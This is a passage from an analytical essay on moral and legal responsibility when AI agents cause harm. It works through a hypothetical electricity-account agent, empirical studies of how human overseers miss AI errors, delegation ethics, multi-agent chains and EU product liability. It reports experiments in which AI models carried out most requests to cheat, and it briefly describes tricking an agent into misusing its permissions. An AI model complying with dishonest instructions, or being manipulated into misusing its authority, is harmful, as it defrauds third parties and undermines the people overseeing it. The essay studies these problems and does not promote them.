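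Suppose this head of product accepts the role. The system now meets the tracing condition, and the tenant has someone who can explain what happened. Knowing they may have to give that explanation should also make the head of product more careful. But in this example everyone took reasonable care, so the head of product isn't culpable either. Tracing removes the excuse that nobody could have been expected to understand the system, but people can still say they did their jobs properly. Meaningful human control can therefore improve answerability and prevent some negligence, but it can't guarantee that somebody is to blame for each injury.

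Santoni de Sio and colleagues also warn that people can remain "in-the-loop" or legally liable while losing the ability to steer the system.

### What overseers miss

Companies rely heavily on people to check AI agents. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites Pan and colleagues' study of 86 deployed systems in 26 domains, which found that 74% relied mainly on human evaluation and 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

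*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such checking works in an experiment with 36 people who could program in Python. Each participant used a coding agent to complete six short tasks. In two of them, the agent's code contained a defect that the supplied tests didn't catch. The instructions had warned that those tests covered only basic functionality. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 such tasks, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed, they rated their confidence in the code four or five out of five.

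Few of them failed through laziness. The researchers traced how far each attempt got:

| How far the participant got | Tasks (of 71) |
|---|---|
| Checked something beyond the compulsory tests | 65 |
| Checked a risk that the task's requirements raised | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26, plus 2 by other routes |

Nearly everyone looked for evidence, but many looked in the wrong place, and in five tasks people saw the evidence but misread it. Similarly, a property manager might check that the tenant's name and address match the account but never open the note.

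Seeing the agent fail visibly helped participants fix later defects, but perhaps only briefly. They fixed the next hidden defect in 12 of 24 tasks when it came right after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when the agent had done one correct piece of work in between. The second group had only six people, so the evidence is weak. If the effect is real, it would make an agent that is nearly always right harder to oversee.

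Better displays may not solve the problem. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of a web-browsing agent, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find a child's ticket price and had estimated it, and only three of those users noticed. The researchers then built an interface that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Accuracy hardly changed (73% with the old display and 77% with the new one), but people who accepted a wrong answer were more confident in it with the new display (4.8 compared with 3.6 on a seven-point scale). Some participants had accepted wrong answers because the agent's steps looked reasonable.

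Professional training only partly protects people from being misled by wrong AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced readers fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports another simulated study, of 223 health professionals, in which correct AI advice made accurate decisions much more likely, but wrong advice pushed accuracy below the level people reached without any advice.

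An AI system can also mislead people by agreeing with them. *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight* (Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Rosenbacke and colleagues on "false confirmation", in which the system endorses a clinician's mistaken first impression. This happens in an estimated 5% to 30% of clinical decisions, depending on how accurate the clinician and the system are. Showing clinicians the system's reasons didn't meaningfully reduce it.

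Then there is the rarity of the errors. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, reanalysed an experiment in which students sorted images of blood cells. When only one image in ten showed a cancerous cell, and the students knew this, they missed 51.1% of the cancerous ones. Majority votes of seven students missed even more. The reason is simple arithmetic. If each reviewer has a chance *p* of catching an error, and their errors are independent, a majority of three catches it with probability

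$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

With *p* at 48.9%, this comes to 48.4%, so three reviewers do slightly worse than one. If instead any one of the three could stop a closure, they would catch 1 − 0.511³, or about 87%, of the errors, but they would also raise more false alarms. The real share caught would be lower, because people who look at the same stream of mostly harmless cases tend to make the same mistakes.

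The electricity agent's grave errors are far rarer than one in ten. Someone who checked every decision for the letting company would read about half a million over 25 years to find one grave error. At two minutes each, checking 20,000 decisions a year would take 667 hours, well over a third of a full-time job, and hardly anyone could stay alert through it. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, by comparison, participants spent 10.8 minutes on the task if they fixed a hidden defect and 5.8 minutes if they did not.

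AI systems with nearly the same accuracy can need different amounts of human review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by 0.3 percentage points. To bring both to 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

These studies don't measure how well a property manager would do. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) criticizes empirical research on oversight for consisting mostly of controlled studies of artificial tasks. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants admitted to checking less because little was at stake, and someone who knew that a tenant's life might depend on the answer would presumably try harder. But experimenters plant errors far more often than a good agent makes them, which should make overseers look better than they are. The exact percentages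 won't carry over to the letting company, but it would be rash for the company to assume that its manager will catch most grave errors.

Organisations can make reviewers more likely to catch a system's mistakes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists known remedies, such as having reviewers reach their own judgement before they see the system's, asking them to give reasons for agreeing as well as disagreeing, and auditing a sample of their approvals. In a field experiment, Epping and colleagues found that people missed fewer rare cases when half of their practice images were positive, even though only a fifth of the real images were. The letting company could copy this by adding invented examples of wrong closures to the manager's queue.

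*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) says that oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether the overseer can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. The electricity agent closed the account without referring it to the manager, so even a perfect reviewer would have had no chance to intervene.

Suppose the software firm now has people review every closure, and they catch 40% of the grave errors. Injuries fall from four a year to 2.4, but a person has now approved each closure that leads to an injury. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude from their results that leaving final approval to the user isn't enough to establish meaningful responsibility. An injured tenant will see only that a person approved the closure, but a reviewer who checked it properly and missed the error has an excuse, and one who approved it without checking properly may have had 200 more to read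 that morning.

### The safety driver in Tempe

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a human operator who takes the blame for the failure of an automated system they had limited control over. The operator shields the system and the company behind it from blame, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish developed the idea from accidents including the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009.

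On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian, and that its designers hadn't allowed for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. It had also cut the crew of its test cars from two people to one.

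The Board found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its drivers among the contributing factors. In 2019 a prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted the safety driver for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment in 2023, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

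The safety driver is only a partial example of a moral crumple zone, because she had some control. She could have watched the road, and she might well have stopped the car if she had. She was at fault, so the crash didn't leave a responsibility gap. But psychologists had known for decades that people stop paying attention to machines that nearly always work. Uber gave one person the job of watching such a machine for hours and had little in place to make sure she was watching. The criminal courts gave Uber none of the blame, but a fair account of the crash would give it a large share.

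If the company made the property manager approve all 20,000 decisions a year, the manager would be in a worse position than the safety driver, exposed to the same blame without having done anything as plainly careless as looking at a phone. This kind of oversight would make someone look responsible on paper and might discourage people from asking who designed the job.

### The epistemic alibi

Hlynskyi thinks that opaque AI systems do further damage even when everyone can see who made a decision, because that person can truthfully say they could not understand the grounds for it. He calls this the epistemic alibi, and distinguishes it from the algorithmic alibi, which hides the person responsible behind the machine.

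Doctors already face a similar problem. *It Is Not About AI, It's About Humans* (Giubilini, 2025) explains that a doctor who accepts an AI system's cancer diagnosis may not know how the system reached it, or how anyone could have prevented a mistake. Hlynskyi asks whether the decision was the doctor's own, whereas the usual question is whether the doctor can be blamed.

Hlynskyi's argument starts from an axiom about dignity, defined as the capacity to bear the irreversible consequences of one's own choices. Drawing on Harry Frankfurt and John Christman, philosophers who connect autonomy with reflection on one's own motives, Hlynskyi argues that a choice is a person's own only if they can evaluate its grounds; causing it is not enough. Someone who passes on a verdict whose grounds they can't examine has caused an outcome without fully deciding it.

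Hlynskyi therefore sets a minimum for how far a person must be able to verify an AI system's judgement. His "Verification Capacity Ladder" has four levels, L1 to L4, and the minimum is L3, "interpretable reconstruction", where the person can rebuild the grounds of the judgement in a form they can assess. The property manager would need to be able to follow how the agent got from the tenant's file to the conclusion that the account was a duplicate. Knowing that the agent is usually right wouldn't be enough, because a track record doesn't show the grounds for this particular closure. Hlynskyi also rejects explanations that another method produces afterwards by approximating what the system did. Such an explanation may sound convincing but leave out what actually produced the judgement, so a manager who endorsed it would be endorsing the wrong grounds.

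This is partly right. Hlynskyi applies the ladder to COMPAS, a risk-assessment program. A judge who lengthens a sentence because of a COMPAS score owes the defendant better reasons than a number. The studies of overseers also support his suspicion of plausible explanations.

But L3 is too demanding as a minimum for all uses of AI. The letting company based its decision to use the agent on trial results that it could read and question, and it never adopted the agent's reasoning about any particular account. By Hlynskyi's own test, the decision to use the agent was the company's, even if nobody can reconstruct how the agent handles a file.

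The minimum can also cause harm. Suppose no available agent reaches L3, so the letting companies go back to clerks and sixteen more tenants a year suffer grave injuries. Hlynskyi acknowledges that avoiding opaque systems means accepting more human error, and calls the conflict tragic, meaning that optimisation cannot remove it. But if the conflict is tragic, it is hard to see why one side should get a fixed minimum and the other shouldn't. Omeljančiuk and colleagues also want clinicians to keep control, but say that clinicians would fail in their professional responsibility if they refused without justification to use a tool that evidence shows reduces errors.

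### Human reasoning is opaque too

The most obvious objection to the epistemic alibi is that people can't fully inspect human reasoning either. Vallor and Vierkant's clinician, for example, couldn't explain her own mistake. If managers could rely only on judgements whose grounds they can reconstruct, they couldn't rely on an experienced clerk who says an account "looks wrong". Nearly all work in organisations depends on such judgements.

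One reply is that human opacity is more familiar. A manager knows from experience that clerks make more mistakes when they are tired or when two tenants have the same surname, and can plan for it. An AI agent may read 10,000 files faultlessly and then fail on one that any clerk would have understood. This is a good reason to test AI systems more thoroughly, but the difference is one of degree, and people will become more familiar with how AI agents fail.

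A manager can question an AI agent as well as a clerk, so the ability to ask for an explanation does not set the two apart. The agent will probably give a fluent answer, but that answer, like the clerk's, may not match what actually caused the closure.

The better reply is that an agent, unlike a clerk, can't be responsible for its decisions. When a clerk acts on a hunch she can't explain, the decision is still hers, and she has to answer for it. The manager who trusted her can share that responsibility without reconstructing her reasoning. When an agent acts in a way it can't explain, the manager has to take full responsibility for the decision or leave part of it with no one. Hlynskyi is right that opacity makes it harder for the manager to take full responsibility, but someone would still need to do so even if the manager could read every step of the agent's reasoning.

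## Handing a task to an agent that cannot accept responsibility

A clerk has to answer for her mistakes partly because she agreed to do the job. When the letting company gives the same job to an AI agent, the agent gets the same power over tenants' electricity without having made that agreement. Delegation is so common that people seldom notice that the delegate's agreement is part of it.

### What a delegate does

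The company first grants the clerk authority by giving her a login and telling her which accounts she may close. The electricity supplier then acts on her instructions as if they came from the company. An AI agent can hold authority in the same way.

The clerk also has to understand the job and accept it. A current AI agent can restate the task, ask what counts as a duplicate and point out a gap in its instructions, so it can understand much of the job. It can also say it will take care of everything, but saying so doesn't commit anyone. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Resnik, Hosseini and Pennock, 2026) argues that journals should not list AI agents as authors, partly because authors must consent to publication and only a moral agent can give valid consent. Accepting a duty to tenants also requires the capacity to give valid consent.

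Because a clerk can refuse an instruction, she shares responsibility if she follows a bad one. *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) describes a disagreement between the philosophers Frances Kamm and Jeff McMahan about a lawyer who evicts a poor tenant for a landlord, knowing that the tenant will be homeless. Kamm holds that only the landlord is responsible for the homelessness. McMahan replies that the lawyer's duty to the client may not outweigh the reason against evicting the tenant, and that the lawyer can resign. AI models also decline requests, and this may protect a tenant just as well. But a model that complies does not reduce the blame on the person who instructed it.

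Afterwards the clerk reports back, and if she has misused her authority, she has to explain herself and may lose her job. An AI agent can report in more detail than any clerk. It can also write an apology, but the tenant would be right to think nobody had apologised.

| Step | Employee | Contractor | Child on an errand | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holds authority | Within the job | Within the contract | For the errand | Within its permissions |
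| Understands the task | Yes | Often better than the client | Partly | Largely |
| Accepts a duty | By taking the job | By signing the contract | Only as far as the child's age allows | In form only |
| Can refuse | Yes, perhaps at some cost | Yes, before signing | Yes, but adults don't rely on the child's judgement | As its training and instructions dictate |
| Reports back | Yes | As the contract requires | Unreliably | Yes, in detail |
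| Answers for misuse | Yes | Yes | A little, mostly to a parent | In form only |

When a qualified electrician wires a socket badly, few people blame the householder who hired them, and this is easy to accept because people can blame the electrician instead. The letting company's AI agent works with something like a contractor's independence, but it cannot be held responsible for its mistakes, so it is harder to excuse the company in the same way.

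The comparison with a child is a better guide to what the company owes. Resnik and colleagues argue that when a three-year-old breaks a plate in a gift shop, the parent may be responsible for failing to supervise. By the same reasoning, a parent who supervised properly might not be to blame. With errands, most of the parent's responsibility lies in deciding whether to send the child. A parent might send a six-year-old next door to borrow some sugar, but not to the chemist to collect a prescription.

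### Innocent agency

Criminal law has long dealt with people who act through someone who is not responsible. Under the doctrine of innocent agency, the person who uses the innocent intermediary is the principal offender, as if they had committed the crime themselves. *The Long Hand*, a blog post by Universitas Scholarium, which is designing a workspace for AI agents, gives a child, a madman and an unwitting postman as examples of such intermediaries.

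In the English case R v Michael (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave his nurse a bottle of laudanum and said it was medicine. The nurse left it on a mantelpiece, and a five-year-old found it and gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, although she had never planned to involve the five-year-old.

Now suppose that a property manager with a grudge, who knows about the tenant's medical device, tells the electricity agent to close the tenant's account. The agent plays much the same part as the five-year-old, and the manager is as guilty as if he had cut the cable himself.

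The doctrine fits the original case badly. It treats the intermediary's act as the act of whoever used them, but it does not supply the intention or knowledge that a serious crime requires. The mother already had that intention. Even if a court treated the closure as the property manager's own act, he wanted to close unneeded accounts and knew nothing about a medical device. At most he could have committed an offence of carelessness, but he was not careless.

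Universitas Scholarium goes further and advises people to regard an AI agent as an extension of their own hand, and its acts as wholly their own, however little they supervise it. The image comes from Jewish law, which distinguishes an appointed agent, who must be able to weigh circumstances, from things that act for a person without any judgement, such as a courtyard that acquires property for its owner. By the post's own account, this is a cautious guess about what courts will decide. It is sensible as a precaution, but people are not to blame for everything their hands do, as with the scientist who stumbled and broke the tube of poison she was holding.

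### Tracing responsibility to the decision to delegate

Porter deals with unforeseen harm more directly, by asking who is responsible for the decision to delegate. Like Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, Porter starts from the drunk driver, who cannot use a loss of control he caused as an excuse. With an autonomous system, losing control is part of the purpose, because people use one to avoid making each decision themselves.

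On Porter's account, people who delegate are tied to the result because they start the task, put the delegate in their own place, and authorise it to act for them. Starting something would not be enough alone, since a person who organises a cricket match is not responsible when the ball knocks out a fielder. But an authorised substitute acts in the delegator's name, so the harm it causes is attributable to the delegator as if they had acted personally.

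Several people delegate to an agent at once. Porter counts among them the user who sets the system to work, the regulators who approve it and the developers who limit its behaviour. For the electricity agent, these would be the letting company and its property manager, the software firm, the model developer and any public body that approved the software.

For Porter, a harm is attributable to someone if others may fairly ask them to justify their part in it. Whether they are also to blame depends on their answer. To avoid blame, they must have taken reasonable care, considered whether the risk was fair (for example, whether the people exposed to it also benefited), and had a purpose good enough to justify imposing it. In Porter's example, a self-driving car taking its owner to the supermarket injures a child. The owner is partly to blame if she made the trip just to enjoy her new car, but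 she may not be if she chose the car because it was safer.

The letting company meets this standard if it chose the agent because the agent injures fewer tenants than clerks do. Suppose a second company uses the same agent, after the same checks, only to save on wages. Its tenants face the same risk, yet by Porter's standard it would be to blame for an injury and the first company would not. That is hard to accept, because a tenant injured by the second company's agent has suffered no greater wrong than one injured by the first's. The second company's motive is still a good reason to watch it closely, since it might have bought the agent even if clerks were safer.

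The drunk-driver comparison also works less well when the delegation was justified. The driver is to blame for the harm he causes because his earlier choice was wrong. A closer comparison is a patient who agrees to a general anaesthetic for a necessary operation and, half awake afterwards, hits a nurse. He knowingly gave up control, but for a good reason, and nobody would blame him for the blow.

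Porter accepts this result. If the people who delegated the task were careful, considered whether the risk was fair and had a good enough purpose, the harm is still attributable to them but none of them is to blame, so the culpability gap remains. The tenant gains the standing to ask the company why it let software close accounts, and the company owes a reply. *Delegated agency and moral responsibility in artificial intelligence* places responsibility "unambiguously" in human actors and institutions. On Porter's distinction, the harm could be attributable to them without their being to blame for it.

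### How delegating shifts blame

People who delegate may also escape blame that they deserve. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, tested this with students in Zurich who played for money in groups of four. Player A could divide 20 points equally, with 5 each, or unequally, with 9 each for A and B and 1 each for the other two. A could also leave the choice to B. Afterwards one of the other two players could spend a point to deduct up to seven points from the rest of the group. In another version, A could leave the choice to a computerised die, which had a 40% chance of producing the unequal split.

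The table shows the average number of points that players took from A and B after an unequal split.

| Version | Who chose the unequal split | Taken from A | Taken from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A could delegate to B | A | 4.27 | 0.75 | 5.02 |
| A could delegate to B | B | 1.31 | 3.96 | 5.27 |
| A could delegate to the die | A | 4.64 | 0.35 | 4.99 |
| A could delegate to the die | The die | 2.98 | 0.68 | 3.66 |

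When A left the choice to B, most of the punishment moved from A to B and the total hardly changed. When A left it to the die, A still escaped about a third of the punishment, but little of it moved to B, and the total fell by about a quarter. Players seem to have partly excused A even though they had nobody else to hold responsible.

Many of the students in A's position delegated to avoid punishment. Only 17% left the choice to B when nobody could punish them, compared with 56% when somebody could. In a ten-round version, the share rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

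People may treat an AI agent more like a person than a die, though it is neither. In an experiment in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026), an AI system told a human to make money, and the human chose to do it by hacking banks. Another version swapped the roles. Participants put more blame on whichever did the hacking, human or AI. Some of the blame for a company's bad decision might therefore shift to software that cannot be held responsible. The Zurich game is only a rough guide to this, because its unequal split was deliberate, whereas the tenant's account was closed by mistake.

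### What people ask machines to do

Delegating can also change what people are willing to have done. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) report 13 experiments, many of which tested honesty. Participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned a cent for every spot they reported, so they could earn more by lying. About 95% of those who reported the rolls themselves were honest.

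Other participants had a machine report their rolls for them. When they had to specify which number it should report for each roll, about 75% were honest. When they chose example data to train it on, about 50% were, and when they set a dial that ran from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit", about 15% were. The dial exaggerates the drop, because only one of its seven settings counted as honest. But the order of the results fits the researchers' explanation that people cheat more when they don't have to spell out the cheating.

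In a further experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language for both a human and an AI agent. By their own account, about a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that they asked the AI to cheat more. Across this die task and a similar one about declaring income, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests to cheat as much as possible, although they earned money by complying. The AI models carried out about 95% of these requests in the die task and about 60% in the income task, where cheating reduced a donation to the Red Cross.

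The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, which are now several generations old, so these percentages are weak evidence about current models. The sums of money were also tiny. Still, the results show that a delegate's power to refuse can prevent cheating. Someone who wants people to do a dishonest job has to find an accomplice, and most of the people asked to cheat outright in these experiments refused.

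Vague instructions also make it harder to tell intended harm from unforeseen harm. Suppose the letting company tells its agent to close as many unneeded accounts as it can, and the agent starts closing accounts that might still be needed. Nobody ordered a wrongful closure, so innocent agency fits poorly, but the company could have foreseen what its instruction would encourage and would deserve blame for giving it.

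Delegation does not always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that it made people behave better in a game where group members must together contribute enough to avert a shared loss. It also describes an experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber in which people who could choose someone to decide on a donation for them tended to pick whoever would give least. The effect probably depends largely on whether the person delegating stands to gain at someone else's expense, as a company that profits from careless closures would.

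### Agents that instruct other agents

AI agents also hand work to one another. Suppose the letting company's agent passes the search for duplicates to another firm's matching agent, and the matching agent has a third agent summarise the notes in each file. The summary leaves out the medical device, the matching agent reports a duplicate, and the letting company's agent closes the account. Nobody at the company has heard of the agent that made the mistake. If each handover preserves such a detail 99 times in 100, a chain of five handovers preserves it about 95 times in 100.

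*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, proposes a framework for chains of delegation. It borrows the term "zone of indifference" from the study of organisations, where it means the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking. An AI agent's zone covers almost everything that its safety training and instructions don't forbid. A slightly wrong instruction can therefore pass through many agents in a long chain, with each acting as "an unthinking router rather than a responsible actor". The researchers want agents to question instructions that are allowed but ambiguous in context.

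They also want contracts to keep each agent accountable for everything it passes on. If the summary is wrong, the letting company's agent holds the matching agent liable, and the matching agent seeks redress from the one that wrote the summary. Each agent checks the work of the next and passes back a signed report. At certain points in the chain, which they call "liability firebreaks", an agent must either accept full liability for everything that follows or stop and ask a human for new authority.

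An AI agent cannot take on liability by itself, because it has no money of its own and cannot owe anyone anything. A person or company has to accept liability for it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents lodge a financial bond before they start work. The bond might pay for the tenant's care and encourage the firms to be careful, but it would not make anyone culpable.

An agent has more reason to stop and ask a human when a step is hard to undo, like cutting off someone's power, though the human may miss the error too. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many such requests start approving them by habit, and that a person who is there only to absorb liability becomes a moral crumple zone. They accept that technical protocols cannot resolve all the ethical questions.

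On Porter's account, who should answer depends largely on whether a human authorised the chain. If the letting company allowed its agent to use other agents, it has to justify that permission. If it never did, the people who built an agent that could bring in others without asking should probably answer.

A chain can also end with a human. Resnik and colleagues imagine a chief research agent that directs other AI agents and robots and hires a few people for tasks the robots can't do. They hold that the scientist in charge must oversee such a system and answer for its results. The people it hires can also refuse a task. If the electricity agent had to send an electrician to disconnect the flat, the electrician might see the medical device and leave the power on.

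### Permissions, logs and identity records

Good records would settle many of the factual questions in such a chain. They settle fewer of the moral ones.

| Record | What it can establish | What it leaves undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | What the agent was free to do, and who allowed it | Whether they should have allowed it |
| Log | What the agent opened, sent and changed, and when | Why it did so, and whether anyone should have foreseen it |
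| Identity record | Which agent acted, and for whom | Whether the person it acted for is to blame |
| Signed report | That one agent vouched for another's work | Whether it checked the work properly |

The common technical standards did not provide all of this when Tomašev and colleagues reviewed them in February 2026. The Model Context Protocol, which connects AI models to tools and data, gave an agent either full use of a tool or none. A2A, which agents use to find one another and exchange tasks, had no standard way to attach proof that a finished task was done properly. AP2, a payment protocol, let a person sign a limit on what an agent could spend but had no way to check the quality of what the agent bought.

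They suggest digital tokens that narrow an agent's authority each time it hands work on. With such a token, the matching agent could read tenants' files but not change them. A token that barred the letting company's own agent from closing any account with a medical note would probably have kept the tenant safe.

A valid permission doesn't show that anyone wanted a particular act. An outsider can trick an agent into misusing authority it properly holds, a weakness computer scientists call the confused deputy problem. The log might then record that the agent closed an account it had permission to close, but investigators would still have to find out whose instruction it had followed.

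Universitas Scholarium proposes recording every refusal together with the rule the agent relied on, and requiring anyone who overrides a refusal to acknowledge it explicitly. These records would be valuable evidence against a manager who saw the warning about the medical device and proceeded anyway. But in the original case the agent raised no objection. Complete records would show that it had permission to close accounts, that it had access to the note, and that no human made a decision about that account on the night it closed.

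## Legal liability and regulation

A court can order someone to compensate the injured tenant even though no human made a decision about the account on the night it closed. Liability often rests on choices made months earlier, and some forms apply even to companies that made no bad choice. The tenant is therefore more likely to receive compensation than to find someone to blame.

### Negligence

To win a negligence claim, the tenant has to show that a defendant owed the tenant a duty of care, took less care than a reasonable person would have, and so caused the injury. In California, people are responsible for injuries that result from their lack of "ordinary care or skill", according to *AB 316* (2025), a briefing for state senators by the Office of Senate Floor Analyses.

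In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand proposed a test of how much care is enough. A reasonable person takes a precaution if its burden, *B*, is smaller than the probability of the harm it would prevent, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*:

$$B < P \times L$$

On the earlier figures, the letting company should expect 0.04 grave injuries a year at £2 million each, and a letter before each closure would prevent three in four of them. *P* × *L* is therefore 0.03 × £2 million, or £60,000 a year. If the company could have sent the letters for £10,000 and didn't, it was probably negligent. Courts don't apply the formula mechanically, but the tenant's lawyers would look for a cheap precaution that the company didn't take.

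In the original case there isn't one, so the claim fails. Negligence law follows culpability fairly closely here, but someone can be negligent in law even after doing the best they could. In the English case Vaughan v Menlove (1837), a man's haystack caught fire and burned his neighbour's cottages. His lawyers argued that he had honestly used his best judgement, but the court held him to the standard of a prudent person.

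### An employer without an employee

Under vicarious liability, an employer is liable for wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work. The letting company would have had to pay for a careless clerk's mistakes even if it had chosen, trained and supervised her faultlessly.

Vicarious liability requires an employee who did something wrong, so it does not help a tenant harmed by software doing a clerk's job. As Mukherjee and Chang explain, current law treats an AI system as property, with no duties to breach. If the company was careful, it may owe nothing for a mistake that would have cost it £2 million had a clerk made it.

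This is the closest legal counterpart to the asymmetry problem, and it is much easier to fix than the moral version. A legislature could make companies pay for an AI agent's mistakes whenever an employee who did the same thing would have been careless. In the tenant's case, the note in the file makes it possible to judge whether an employee would have been careless.

Roman slave law is an uncomfortable precedent for AI liability. It denied slaves legal personhood but let them trade, and Mukherjee and Chang describe how it made their masters liable. A master who had ordered a transaction was liable for all of it. If the slave was managing a fund the master had set aside, the master was liable only up to the fund's value.

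Under strict liability, a defendant can be liable even if they took reasonable care. The law traditionally reserves it for things like explosives and wild animals, which have little in common with managing electricity accounts. Product liability is a form of strict liability that applies to makers and sellers, and it gives the tenant the best chance of a successful claim.

| Type of claim | What the tenant must prove | Likely result in the original case | What winning would show about blame |
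|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Somebody took too little care | Fails | Somebody fell below the legal standard and is probably to blame |
| Vicarious liability | An employee did wrong | Fails, though it would succeed for a careless clerk | The employee was at fault, not necessarily the employer |
| Strict liability for a dangerous activity | The activity caused the injury | Probably fails | Nothing |
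| Product liability | The agent was defective and the defect caused the injury | Has a fair chance against the software firm under the new EU rules | Nothing |

### Product liability in the European Union

The European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces 1985 rules that left it unclear whether software was a product. The new directive treats software as a product, whether it runs on the customer's own machine or in the cloud, and AI providers as manufacturers. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*. EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives the same date as the deadline for member states to put the directive into national law. The 1985 rules still cover older products, but a product that is substantially modified after that date, including through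 an AI system's continued learning, can count as new.

If the flat were in an EU country and the agent were new enough, the tenant could claim compensation for the injury from the software firm. If a defect in the AI model made the agent defective, the model developer would also be liable, and the tenant could recover the whole sum from either. The software firm couldn't limit its liability by contract or reduce what it owed the tenant by showing that the letting company had also been careless.

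The directive does not normally cover the letting company, because the company only uses the product. The company would be covered if it put its own name on the agent and presented itself as the maker, or if it changed the agent substantially.

The parties would probably dispute whether the agent was defective. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. The software firm would argue that nobody can expect perfection, and that its agent injures a fifth as many people as clerks do. The tenant would answer that the public can expect software not to cut off a medical device when the file mentions one. The directive doesn't settle which comparison a court should use. The tenant's case would be much stronger if the agent tended to overlook notes about devices. One successful claim could also help later victims, because the directive's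 preamble would let a court treat a product as defective if it belongs to the same series as one already proven defective, and copies of the same software are nearly identical.

The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A tenant with a plausible claim can ask the court to order the firm to disclose its evidence, and if the firm refuses, the court must presume a defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the tenant need only show that a defect, or its causal link to the injury, is likely, and the court must then presume it. The firm can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

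A developer also has a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. The test is the most advanced knowledge accessible to anyone, so it doesn't matter what the firm's own engineers knew. The developer in the tenant's case had published the model's known weaknesses, and if overlooking notes was among them, the defence fails. If nobody could have found the fault, the tenant might still go uncompensated, although member states may remove the defence for particular types of product and set up compensation schemes for people who can't recover damages from anyone.

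The directive would not compensate some people even if the agent was plainly defective. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), and damage to property and private data, but not purely financial loss or discrimination. A tenant whose only harm was losing a day's paid work because the power was off would need a different claim.

The European Commission had also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to prove that a defendant's fault caused the harm an AI system did. It could have helped in claims against companies that use AI as well as those that make it. The Commission withdrew the proposal, on 11 February 2025 according to the legal news service Law360. Because the proposal concerned claims based on fault, it would not have helped a tenant injured when nobody was at fault.

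### The AI Act's oversight duties

The EU's AI Act of 2024 aims mainly to prevent harm. Article 14 requires makers of "high-risk" systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding the systems' limits, guarding against trusting them too much, and being able to stop them. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

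These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending regulation postponed them. The law firm Cooley reports that this regulation came into force on 27 July 2026. According to Garrigues, another law firm, the new date is 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as education and employment, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator, also gives December 2027 for the listed areas.

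The list includes safety components used in supplying electricity, but software that opens and closes customers' accounts is probably not one. Even if it were, a human overseer couldn't stop a closure that the agent never referred to them.

The oversight duties could matter more after an accident. Under the product liability directive, a court presumes that a product is defective if it does not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of harm that occurred. A maker could lose a case partly because its system lacked the required logging features.

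### Blaming the machine in court

In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot suggested that Moffatt could book at full price and apply for the discount afterwards. Air Canada's staff later refused the discount because the airline didn't accept late applications. Moffatt won C$812.02, including fees, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

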